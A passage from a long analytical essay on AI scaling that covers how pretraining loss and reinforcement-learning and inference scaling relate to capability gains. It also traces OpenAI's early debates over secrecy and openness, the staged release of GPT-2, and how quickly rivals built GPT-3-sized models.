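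METR's article also discusses what further data would help. The training compute of each base model would help most in separating the effect of compute from that of methods. A developer could do this more directly by training two small models with the same compute, one with the 2023 recipe and one with the 2026 recipe. Reporting loss per byte on several kinds of text would remove the effect of the tokenizer and reveal any shift towards code.

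Time will also help answer the question. If loss keeps falling at 0.156 a year, OpenAI will get from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months, compared with nearly three years at the old rate. According to Mowshowitz, the unreleased model that METR left out of its fit already has a loss well below GPT-6.2's, so the catch-up had not ended by November 2026. The loss can't keep falling at the new rate for long, because it would reach zero in about five years, and no model can predict code perfectly.

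### What the sceptics got right and wrong

The November 2024 reports that pretraining gains had stalled were accurate about OpenAI. Mowshowitz concludes from the curve that, apart from the gains from GPT-4.5's larger size, the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models. Anthropic's curve kept falling, so the evidence for an industry-wide pause is weaker.

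AI also kept improving during the pause in pretraining. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. Developers had found that extra compute improved models more when used for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, so they had a good reason to delay larger base models even if those would have worked.

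Many sceptics wrongly treated the pause as permanent. Sutskever was more careful and expected research to restart progress, and according to gw it did. But OpenAI apparently needed the new methods to make larger runs work, not as a substitute for scale, and then it scaled up again. The supply of text didn't stop the loss from falling either, but outsiders can't see OpenAI's training data, so they can't tell whether it found more text or learned more from what it had.

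Marcus keeps to his position in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, noting that his 2022 essay was about the limits of pure scaling. He credits much of the recent progress to symbolic tools, such as programs that run and check a model's code, and sees this as vindicating his approach. These tools may explain part of the gains in finished products, but they can't explain the 2026 fall in loss. OpenAI measured that on base models, which predict the next token without a code interpreter or anything to check their answers.

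The AAAI respondents doubted that scaling current approaches would produce general intelligence, and a lower loss on OpenAI's code is little evidence either way. If gw and OpenAI are right about the causes, the 2026 fall in loss required two years of new methods as well as more chips, and someone who doubted that scale alone is enough could fairly count that as support.

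## Do reinforcement learning and longer reasoning scale in the same way?

OpenAI's models kept improving while their pretraining loss barely changed, because the company had found two other ways to use compute. One is reinforcement learning (RL) on tasks whose answers a program can check. The other is inference (running a trained model), where the model can write out a much longer chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI combined the two in o1, which it previewed in September 2024.

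### How a model learns to reason

The developer starts with a pretrained model and gives it a problem with a known answer, such as a contest mathematics question. The model writes several attempts, including its reasoning, and a program checks the final answers. Training then adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. Over many problems, the model learns habits that lead to right answers, such as checking a step or starting again after a dead end.

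RL and longer reasoning both fit the scaling hypothesis, since they are general methods and Amodei's list of things to scale already allowed for an objective based on reaching a goal. But OpenAI could not have got the same result just by letting GPT-4 write for longer, because the extra inference compute was not worth buying until somebody had found the training method. Ord estimated in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) that RL had enabled o1 to make good use of chains of reasoning about 30 times longer, and that the longer chains contributed more of the gain than RL did directly.

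Models also learn slowly from RL. In pretraining, a passage of 5,000 tokens gives the model 5,000 corrections. In RL, an attempt of the same length gets a single right-or-wrong grade, which carries at most one bit of information. If the model succeeds once in a hundred tries, the grade carries only about 0.08 bits on average, because failure was nearly certain. Ord estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining. RL therefore works best once pretraining has enabled the model to get some answers right.

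### The same shape at a different price

In February 2026 Patel asked Amodei what the scaling hypothesis was at that point. Patel said the public had seen how pretraining loss fell over many orders of magnitude of compute, but RL had "no publicly known scaling law". Amodei replied that he still held his 2017 view. He said other companies had published results in which scores on contest mathematics were log-linear in training time, meaning that each tenfold increase added about the same number of points, and that Anthropic saw this too on a wide variety of RL tasks.

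Anthropic has not published those curves. OpenAI has published some of its own, and Ord used them to estimate how much compute the gains require. OpenAI's two o1 charts show scores on AIME, a mathematics contest for American high school students, rising in a nearly straight line as compute grows about 100-fold. The score rose from 20% to 80% with more inference compute, but only from 33% to 66% with more RL compute. Because the RL line is about half as steep, Ord concluded that going from 20% to 80% through RL would take twice as many orders of magnitude, or 10,000 times the compute. A later OpenAI chart covering o1 and o3 shows scores rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. These scores imply that the gain from 20% to 80% would take about 4,000 to 11,000 times the compute, depending on whether one fits a straight line or an S-curve, so Ord's figure is reasonable.

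Amodei and Ord therefore agree about the shape of the curve. They could both be right, because a log-linear trend can be cheap or prohibitively expensive to follow.

Ord's comparison with pretraining is much less certain. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the last. A 2021 study of board games by Jones and a separate estimate from Epoch AI suggest that matching a 100-fold increase in training takes about 1,000 times more inference. Ord doubled the orders of magnitude for RL, from three to six, and got a million. If the right figure for inference were 300, the figure for RL would be about 90,000. The calculation also assumes that an exchange rate measured mostly on mathematics applies to general ability.

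Scaling up RL was still good value at first because developers had spent so little on it. The table shows how much the total training cost rises when a developer multiplies RL compute by ten and keeps pretraining the same.

| RL compute before the increase, as a share of pretraining | Rise in total training compute |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times |
| 10% | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 5.5 times |
| 1,000% | 9.2 times |

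The first row is Ord's illustration of the step from o1 to o3. Based on a chart in Grok 4's launch video, he thought that xAI had already reached the third row with that model, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far behind. He expected perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase in RL compute after GPT-5. Epoch AI is less sure about Grok 4 and puts its RL compute somewhere between 10% and 100% of pretraining, so the next tenfold increase might have multiplied xAI's total training cost by anywhere from 1.8 to 5.5.

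Progress did not slow after Ord's forecast. The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index rose from 155.1 in December 2025 (GPT-5.2 Pro) to 162.5 in June 2026 (Claude Fable 5), or about 15 points a year, roughly the same pace as in the two years before. This is poor evidence about RL, though, because pretraining, which Ord had assumed was stalled, had begun to improve again by then. His arithmetic on RL could be right even though he was too pessimistic about what more compute could achieve.

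### Experiments on RL curves

Patel's objection was already a little out of date when he made it. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, had spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on RL runs to see which design choices mattered and whether anyone could predict the results. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each run. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives the formula:

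r(C) = r₀ + (A − r₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here r(C) is the score after an amount C of RL compute, r₀ is the score at the start and A is the ceiling that the run approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how sharply the curve rises. With B equal to 1, the curve looks like this:

| RL compute | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| one tenth of C_mid | 9% |
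| C_mid | 50% |
| 10 × C_mid | 91% |
| 100 × C_mid | 99% |

The first two tenfold increases in compute add 41 points each, which looks log-linear, but the third adds only 8. After that, the distance to the ceiling shrinks roughly in proportion to C^(−B), the same form as the pretraining law's approach to its floor. In practice, pretraining exponents for language are so small that the curve bends very slowly, while a single RL recipe on a single model can achieve most of its possible gain within a few orders of magnitude of compute.

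Khatri and colleagues tested the formula by running their best recipe, ScaleRL, for 100,000 GPU-hours on a model with 8 billion parameters. The score closely followed the curve they had extrapolated. A 50,000 GPU-hour run on a larger model, built from 16 experts, was also stable. Scores on the 2024 AIME questions, which were not in the training data, showed a consistent trend.

According to the survey, the larger model matched the smaller one with a sixth of the RL compute and then overtook it. Longer answers and larger batches also raised the performance ceiling, though they slowed the early gains. The ceiling therefore depends on the model and the training recipe. That weakens Ord's extrapolation somewhat, because a developer can raise the ceiling by enlarging the base model and improving the recipe while adding RL compute. It also means that RL depends on the older approach of scaling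 up the base model.

These experiments are small by industry standards. Epoch AI records that OpenAI needed 2.1 million GPU-hours to train gpt-oss-120b, a mid-sized open-weight model, about 20 times as many as the longest run here. Academic work on RL budgets is also at an early stage. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026), from a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, studies how best to allocate the compute used to generate attempts in RL, a question similar to the one Chinchilla answered for pretraining.

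### Who pays for longer reasoning?

A developer pays for training once but pays for inference every time somebody uses the model. If a result requires 30 times as many reasoning tokens, delivering it costs about 30 times as much, no matter how many customers there are. Ord notes that leading developers already spend more on running their models than on training them, so longer reasoning multiplies the larger of the two costs.

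RL can reduce that cost. Ord estimates that ten times the RL compute improves a model about as much as letting it write three times as many tokens. In his o1-to-o3 example, a developer with many users could avoid tripling its running costs by raising its training cost by less than a tenth. He found the same threefold gap in tokens between o3 and GPT-5 on two other tests, of software engineering and science questions. This only weakly supports his estimate, because OpenAI has not disclosed how much RL went into GPT-5, and Ord inferred a tenfold increase from the gap itself.

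Ord regards inference scaling as giving a model more time to solve a problem rather than making it more intelligent. The difference may not matter to a customer who needs the problem solved, but it matters a good deal for the scaling hypothesis, whose supporters expected extra compute to produce a better model that everyone could then use cheaply.

In late 2024, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor accepted in *Is AI progress slowing down?* that inference scaling was real and might bring rapid gains, but they expected the gains to be unpredictable and uneven between fields. Ord's survey of published charts partly supports this. Scores commonly rise from 20% to 80% with 100 times the inference compute, especially on tests that need a lot of reasoning, but for some pairs of model and test they level off earlier or climb more slowly.

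### Does the training carry over to other work?

RL needs a way to tell success from failure. Sholto Douglas, who works on scaling RL at Anthropic, said in Patel's 2025 interview *How Does Claude 4 Think?* that RL had conclusively reached expert human reliability only in mathematics and competitive programming. Developers have since paid for training environments that also cover ordinary office software.

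Patel sees these environments as a sign that something is missing. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he argued that people do not rehearse every program they might use. In his view, if models will soon learn on the job, building in spreadsheet skills beforehand is pointless, and if they won't, human-level AI is not close. He quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who compares the practice to the expert systems of earlier decades, when companies paid specialists to write their knowledge into programs. This argument extends Sutton's complaint about built-in knowledge to the training data.

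Amodei answers that nobody is trying to cover every skill. He expects RL to generalise as GPT-2 did, once developers move from contest mathematics to code and then to many other tasks. He also noted that a trained model can already learn a lot from a long prompt. He told Patel that skills were carrying over from tasks that can be checked to tasks that can't, but he named the latter, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel, as his one fundamental uncertainty even over ten years.

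Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives some support to the doubters. It compares four measures of progress and finds a clear acceleration in three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. The fourth, WeirdML, gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed RL at such conditions. But it has only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which is too little to rule out an acceleration.

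### One speed-up or two?

Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024, based on 17 record-setting models. It fitted two straight lines constrained to meet at a break, and the slope of its index rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The 90% confidence interval is 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the slopes and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the break.

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, after that whole interval. Reasoning models could still explain the acceleration, because lines that must meet cannot represent a sudden jump, so the fit has to start the steep line early. In its 2026 report, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. This predicted later results best on the three accelerating measures, and it showed both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as fast for reasoning models. OpenAI's scores in Epoch AI's earlier dataset also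 show the jump.

| Period | Change in OpenAI's score | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-4o, March 2023 to May 2024 | 125.8 to 128.3 | about 2 |
| GPT-4o to o1, May to December 2024 | 128.3 to 142.3 | about 24 |
| o1 to GPT-5.2, December 2024 to December 2025 | 142.3 to 152.0 | about 10 |

The exact rates depend on which models one picks, and GPT-4's own score could plausibly lie anywhere from 115 to 133.

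In November 2026 nostalgebraist explained why he suspects that RL is also behind Anthropic's speed-up. Only OpenAI accelerated in 2024. It roughly doubled its pace and overtook the others, so its progress became the industry's trend. Anthropic doubled its own pace only in late 2025, and then took the lead. The industry as a whole did not double its pace twice, since it is not now moving four times as fast as at the start.

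In line with this, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of the speed-up falls from about 2 to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. But Anthropic had already released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, and it scored 7.5 points above the previous Sonnet from four months earlier. The arrival of RL at Anthropic therefore can't explain the late-2025 break, which would have to come from the company doing much more RL or doing it much better.

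Whether this counts as a compute effect or a method effect depends partly on which compute is counted. In Ord's example, OpenAI used ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, but total training compute rose by only about 9%. Someone comparing total compute with ability, as growth accounting does, would credit nearly all of the gain to better methods, while someone looking at RL alone would see a tenfold scale-up with the expected return. I'd say that in 2024 OpenAI found a new method that made a small amount of compute unusually productive.

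METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause in Anthropic's case. A test based on total compute could miss a shift of existing compute from pretraining to RL, but Mowshowitz quotes METR as saying it saw training compute for each domain separately, so it would probably have noticed such a shift.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points to the compute that researchers use for experiments. He works with a model in which progress in methods is proportional to

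labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45.

With experiment compute fixed, labour would have to grow about 3.5 times to double the rate of progress. If both grow together, doubling each is enough. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers had become more productive would have a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments, and that allowing for this cuts AI's share of the speed-up from METR's 80% to below half. His argument relies on Anthropic's incentives, so it is more a reason to doubt the 80% than a measurement of the true share.

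The next year should help to separate these explanations. OpenAI's trend stayed roughly straight after its break in 2024, according to nostalgebraist. If Anthropic's trend does the same, a one-time gain from RL is the more likely cause. If it keeps getting steeper without a matching rise in compute, METR's explanation becomes more likely.

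## Why did OpenAI treat scaling as a secret?

Most of the evidence that scaling works appeared in 2020 or later, but by 2019 some OpenAI staff were already sure enough of it to worry that rivals would find out. Documents from *Musk v. Altman* help explain why. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who left its board in 2018, sued its chief executive Sam Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its investor Microsoft in 2024, and the case came to trial in April 2026. The documents show that OpenAI's founders expected from the beginning to become less open, before they thought of hiding the importance of scale.

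### The emails of January 2016

OpenAI launched in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. While drafting the announcement with Musk, Altman wrote that it would focus on "disseminating AI technology as broadly as possible". On 2 January 2016, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, emailed Musk and objected to interviews in which Musk and his colleagues had praised open-source AI, meaning AI whose code anyone can use. Hassabis thought their approach was "actually very dangerous" and sent a link to "Should AI Be Open?", an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection on the forum LessWrong, leaves out the sender's name, but the court's copy in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) includes it.

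Musk forwarded the email to his co-founders, and Ilya Sutskever replied with a summary of the essay. The essay's argument depends on a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system very quickly becomes far more capable than people, and on safe AI being harder to build than unsafe AI. If both hold, publishing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build unsafe AI. Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should "start being less open" as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in its name meant everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short term, and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup" to the email.

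This argument depends on a hard takeoff. If AI improves slowly instead, many groups will have systems of similar ability and can restrain a reckless one. Brockman used that reasoning in March 2016, in answers he drafted for the magazine Wired, to defend putting AI in many hands. In the same answers, he wrote that giving research away was the best approach in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately.

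Sutskever's argument also assumes that the reckless actor has the hardware but lacks the knowledge. In early 2016 he thought the missing knowledge was ideas. In February he told Musk that nobody could build AI yet "because we lack key ideas", and that massive clusters of computers helped but "play a less important role". So the January emails are good evidence that OpenAI expected to become secretive, but not that it was hiding the importance of scale. By mid-2017 Sutskever had come to believe that most progress came from running big experiments quickly. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Musk's car company Tesla, wrote to Musk that compute was probably necessary, and "possibly even sufficient", for artificial general intelligence (AGI).

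If scale is what matters, Sutskever's worry becomes more serious, because a rival with a lot of hardware needs only confidence to train a larger model and doesn't have to learn a new algorithm first. Google, which owned DeepMind, had the most hardware.

### Openness as a way to hire

OpenAI's founders discussed limits on openness before the lab existed. In June 2015 Altman proposed to Musk "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". That October he suggested a safety board to act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). In November he planned bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, and he planned to mention this in researchers' contracts.

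Openness was immediately useful for recruiting, though, because OpenAI paid less than its competitors and researchers build their careers on published work. Musk wrote that the whole point of the December announcement was to attract top talent. Brockman wanted it to appeal to the research community, "or at least the subset we want to hire". Two years later, Brockman told Musk in an email that OpenAI's biggest tool was "the moral high ground". To keep it, he wrote, OpenAI should be seen as providing a public good to researchers and keeping other developers open by example. In the same email, he wrote that OpenAI did not encourage its staff to write papers.

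OpenAI (2024) later quoted Sutskever's email in a public reply to Musk's legal claims, as evidence that Musk had understood that the mission did not require open-sourcing AGI. The quotation stops just before the remark about recruitment. The full email still supports OpenAI's point, but it also shows that Sutskever valued sharing at least partly as a way to hire people.

At the trial, Musk's lawyer described OpenAI as a charity for "the safe, open development of artificial intelligence". OpenAI's lawyer told the jurors that there was no record of a promise to open-source everything, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, so it did not have to decide what OpenAI had promised about openness.

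### Hao's account of 2019

The technology reporter Karen Hao describes OpenAI's secrecy in 2019 in her book *Empire of AI* (2025). The book is the source of the remark that the secret of OpenAI's work would fit on a grain of rice. Hao reports that people at OpenAI wrote strategy papers on a computer with no internet connection and compared their project to the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb. Altman argued that an authoritarian state might build AGI first, so it was important for OpenAI to build it sooner and protect what it knew. Some employees questioned this argument.

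One weakness of this argument is that a developer who fears a hostile government will win a race has reason to speed up as well as to hide its methods, and speeding up makes a race more likely. The argument also serves the developer's commercial interests, so outsiders can't easily tell whether its leaders believe it.

OpenAI did not cooperate with Hao's book, and she is a strong critic of the company. In the Scientific American interview *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, she called the pursuit of AGI "a faith-based idea" and compared AI companies to colonial empires. But she said it was "really hard to figure out" whether Altman believed the grand claims about AGI or had found it politically useful to draw on other people's belief in them.

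The court documents support parts of her account. Altman had suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" to Musk in May 2015, though he wanted its technology to belong to the world through a non-profit. In July 2017 Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever a news article about China's plans for AI and warned that the Chinese would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". Brockman replied that he agreed completely. He proposed that OpenAI stay a non-profit until the end of 2017, then become a for-profit company that also made hardware, and eventually a government project. These emails were private and written two years before the events Hao describes, so the fear of a foreign state was probably sincere for at least some of the founders.

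Nothing in the emails confirms the grain of rice or the offline computer, but people who take such precautions are unlikely to describe them there. In December 2018 Altman offered to discuss fundraising and OpenAI's changing hardware plans with Musk, but said he would prefer not to put either in an email. The surviving record may therefore leave out much of what OpenAI's leaders thought about scale, the subject they were most careful about.

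The emails suggest that the secret was fairly new in 2019. In January 2018, Brockman set out a three-year plan for Musk that included custom chips and a massive data centre, but his "credible path" for the software was self-play, in which AI systems improve by competing against one another. He did not mention training ever larger language models.

### Three reasons for secrecy

Accounts of this period tend to mix three motives, each of which would lead a laboratory to hide something different. OpenAI may have wanted to protect a commercial lead over richer companies. It may have feared that people would misuse its models, for example to produce propaganda. Or it may have feared that developers who learned that scaling worked would race to build bigger models without taking enough care.

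| Motive | What the laboratory would hide | What it could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial lead | Models and training methods that competitors could use | Results that attract staff, customers and investors |
| Fear of misuse | Trained models | Evidence that scaling works |
| Fear of a race | Evidence that scaling works | Small or outdated models |

Fear of a race best explains the grain of rice, because the word "scale" could persuade a rival laboratory to buy more chips but would not help a propagandist. Sutskever's 2016 argument is closest to this motive, although the harm he had in mind would take only one reckless developer rather than a race.

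In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI wrote that it published most of its AI research, but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this in the future and to make it more important to share research on safety, policy and standards. Those concerns could include both misuse and a race. Elsewhere in the Charter, OpenAI worried about a race in the late stages of AGI development that left no time for safety precautions. It promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shared its values and was close to AGI, typically once that project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

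The Charter gives no commercial reason for publishing less, but it makes commercial and safety reasons hard to separate. OpenAI wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to influence AI's effects on society. If safety requires a lead, then anything that protects the lead, including secrecy, counts as a safety measure.

Some people around OpenAI were thinking about competitors. Two months before the Charter, Karpathy had warned Musk that other companies could immediately copy any advance OpenAI published and use it at a larger scale. He thought that by doing research in the open without the money to compete, OpenAI might be helping Google "for free". The risk was real, as Sutskever had told Musk in July 2017 that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's published algorithms in its own work, though he mentioned it in a list made up mostly of OpenAI's achievements. Musk received a draft of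 the Charter a week before its release and replied "Sounds fine".

### Withholding GPT-2

The publishing clause in OpenAI's Charter had its first big test on 14 February 2019, when *Better language models and their implications* announced GPT-2. OpenAI released only a much smaller version of the model and a technical paper, and withheld the full model, its training data and its training code. It said it was worried that people would use the model to generate "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", and it quoted the clause.

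In the same announcement, OpenAI described GPT-2 as a "direct scale-up" of its predecessor, with more than ten times the parameters and data, and said it expected further gains from more compute and data. It added that others had published similar hypotheses. OpenAI therefore withheld the model while publishing the idea that its staff were supposedly guarding, which fits a fear of misuse much better than a fear of a race.

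The scaling hypothesis was public, but it may still have been a secret in a weaker sense. Few researchers believed that scaling would go much further, while OpenAI was confident that it would because of results others had not seen. That confidence was OpenAI's advantage, so staff could reasonably have worried about rivals coming to share it.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four stages. MIT Technology Review reported that in May the company switched from withholding the model to this "staged release", and meanwhile shared the full model with selected research institutions. The parameter counts in the table are OpenAI's corrected figures.

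| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% |

During these months OpenAI and its partners studied the risks. Researchers at Cornell found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda for four ideologies. When OpenAI released the full model, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far, and noted that motivated people could build such models themselves anyway.

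By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of OpenAI's. None of the groups had publicly released a model of GPT-2's full size by then, and two had copied OpenAI's staged release. Withholding the weights therefore seems to have kept the full model from the public for a while, but it didn't stop other laboratories from learning how to make one.

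OpenAI had acknowledged in February that some researchers could reproduce its results. It said it hoped mainly to limit how many organisations did so at first and to gain time for discussion. It also wrote that nobody could control research into the underlying methods without slowing down AI as a whole.

Some critics accused OpenAI of generating hype, a charge discussed in KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), by a former OpenAI intern. The writer had worked on dialogue systems in 2016, when it was hard to find a single plausible sentence in their output, and was "pretty shocked" by GPT-2's story about English-speaking unicorns, so concern about the model was understandable. But the decision to withhold the full model also set off a wave of news stories about research too dangerous to release, as The Gradient's *OpenAI* described. Whatever its purpose, the announcement drew far more attention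 to large language models than an ordinary paper would have, which a company trying to keep scaling quiet would have wanted to avoid.

Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, now calls the fear "a misplaced worry", but credits it with leading OpenAI to its strategy of releasing models step by step so that society can adapt. He has an interest in this account because it presents an error as the origin of the company's current policy. But it is consistent with the record, since OpenAI stopped withholding GPT-2 after finding little evidence of the harm it had feared.

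### Why publish the scaling laws?

If scaling was a secret, OpenAI published the evidence for it in its January 2020 paper on scaling laws and its May 2020 paper on GPT-3. Anyone who read both could estimate what a larger model would cost and how far its loss would fall.

OpenAI did not release GPT-3. It offered access through an API, an online service that lets developers use the model without having a copy. In September 2020 it also announced an exclusive licence for Microsoft, which received a copy of GPT-3 for its own products, while OpenAI could still sell access to everyone else. Two days after the announcement, Musk posted that this seemed like "the opposite of open". Local News Matters reports that Musk stood by this at the trial, but said that Altman had later reassured him. According to The Verge, Altman wrote to him that October that OpenAI could not "hold a candle to DeepMind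 without many billions of dollars", and that Microsoft was the best way to get them.

Keeping the model private fits the commercial motive, because OpenAI could sell access to it. It also fits a fear of misuse, since a company that runs its own service can cut off abusive users. Publishing the papers is harder to explain. Publication did little to increase misuse, but it gave Google the kind of free help that Karpathy had warned about and gave every developer a reason to join a race.

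The trial exhibits that The Verge describes don't cover the decision to publish the 2020 papers, so we can only infer the reasons. OpenAI may have published them to help with recruitment. Sutskever had defended sharing on those grounds, and surprising results attract ambitious researchers. Brockman had told Musk that OpenAI did not encourage papers, so it did not publish simply out of habit.

OpenAI may also have published because it needed money. A curve relating compute to performance can help a company raise billions of dollars, because it predicts what the money will buy. But OpenAI could have shown investors the curve in private, and Altman was discussing Microsoft's investment with Musk by April 2019, before the scaling laws appeared. The papers may have helped more with customers, who had to hear about GPT-3 before they would pay for it.

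OpenAI may also have thought it would lose little by publishing. It had just seen several groups reproduce GPT-2 within six months, and Baidu's researchers had published similar curves in 2017. If rivals were going to work out the idea soon, OpenAI could at least take the credit, and its lead would then depend on money and engineering. This is the most plausible explanation, but it conflicts with Hao's account, in which staff thought the idea was well worth guarding. Perhaps different people at OpenAI held these views, although Amodei both kept his own statement of the idea in an internal document and guided the work on the published scaling laws.

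OpenAI may also have published the scaling laws for safety reasons, because they let governments and outside researchers forecast AI progress, and the company's Charter had promised to share more research on safety and policy. But Kaplan and colleagues also explained how to train a better model with a given amount of compute, which was most useful to people who wanted to build one.

In an email to OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022, quoted by Willison (2026), Altman proposed releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, before Stability, a rival company, or someone else did. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". The email is about giving away an old model rather than research, so it can't explain the 2020 papers, but it does show that sharing can have a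 commercial motive, as withholding can.

Amodei, Kaplan and several former colleagues had left OpenAI to found Anthropic by the time they published *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). They wrote there that predictable improvement with scale, together with the appearance of useful abilities, was driving rapid development. By that reasoning, their 2020 scaling laws paper was one of the publications most likely to encourage a race. If they already thought so when they published it, they accepted that risk. If they didn't, fear of a race can't have been their main reason for treating scaling as a secret.

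## How quickly did other developers copy the idea?

By the end of May 2020 any developer could read how OpenAI had built GPT-3 and estimate what a larger model would cost. Rivals' response tests two arguments about secrets, one from the atomic age and one from 2020, that lead to opposite expectations.

### Two arguments about secrets

In *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, a chapter of his 1950s book on information and society, the mathematician Norbert Wiener thought that governments overrated secrecy. During World War II, an equation he had helped to solve came up in three separate military projects. Secrecy kept the teams apart, so each had to find the solution for itself, causing a delay of at least six months.

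*The Scaling Hypothesis* quotes Wiener, who compares science to codebreaking. It helps a codebreaker most to know that the message isn't gibberish, and a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is likewise "some 50% of his way toward that answer". Wiener concludes that the only secret the United States might have kept about the atomic bomb was that it was possible, and that it gave this away by using one. He expected other countries to build their own within a few years, because enough of them had able scientists and laboratories.

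The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The historian Michael Gordin reports in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that this was sooner than almost every American forecast. Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had told the Senate that the Soviets would probably need 15 to 20 years if they worked in complete secrecy.

That fits Wiener's argument, but he was writing after the Soviet test, and the test is weak evidence about the effect of knowing that a bomb was possible. Soviet physicists had started work in the middle of the war, and spies inside the Manhattan Project had passed on details of the American programme. Uranium and heavy industry delayed the Soviets more than physics did, partly because Groves's organisation controlled 97% of the world's known uranium. According to Gordin, no country has built a bomb faster than the Manhattan Project's three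 and a half years, although every country that built one later knew it was possible.

Gwern expected scaling to follow the opposite pattern to the one Wiener described. In 2020 he thought that DeepMind and Google Brain, Google's main AI research group, had the chips, money and people to build their own GPT-3, but might not do so even after seeing OpenAI's. He thought they lacked "the courage of their convictions". He called the truth of the scaling hypothesis a secret that OpenAI was betting on, even though OpenAI had published it, because so few others believed it.

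Gwern supports this with a remark by Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who said that the ideas for large neural networks already existed and that, besides data and compute, "conviction" was missing. Sutskever seems to have been talking about the earlier success of neural networks in general, since he mentions supervised (human-labelled) data, whereas GPT-3 learned mostly from unlabelled text. The remark is still good evidence of what he thought had delayed his field.

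### Who trained a model like GPT-3, and when?

On 26 October 2020, five months after the paper, Gwern recorded that no other developer had a model near GPT-3's size. None had even passed the 17 billion parameters of Microsoft's Turing-NLG, which was older than GPT-3. (He left out models made of many experts, because their parameter counts look more impressive than they are.)

Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), a study for the think tank Rethink Priorities, traced what followed. The table lists the main models of roughly GPT-3's size by announcement date.

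| Announced | Model | Developer | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion |
| April 2021 | PanGu-α | Huawei and partners, China | 207 billion |
| May 2021 | HyperCLOVA | Naver, South Korea | 204 billion |
| August 2021 | Jurassic-1 Jumbo | AI21 Labs, Israel | 178 billion |
| October 2021 | Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion |
| October 2021 | Yuan 1.0 | Inspur, China | 245 billion |
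| December 2021 | Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion |
| December 2021 | ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu, China | 260 billion |
| April 2022 | PaLM | Google | 540 billion |
| May 2022 | OPT-175B | Meta | 175 billion |
| July 2022 | BLOOM | BigScience, an international project | 176 billion |
| August 2022 | GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and Zhipu.AI, China | 130 billion |

Parameter counts are only a rough guide to a model's quality. PanGu-α had more parameters than GPT-3, but its developers trained it with only about a sixth of the compute, and it was almost certainly weaker.

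Announcement dates are also misleading for the most important case, DeepMind's Gopher. DeepMind trained it for 920 hours (about 38 days) in November and December 2020 and published nothing about it for a year. When Gwern took the lack of published models as a sign that rivals didn't believe in scaling, DeepMind was about to start training a model better than GPT-3, or had just started.

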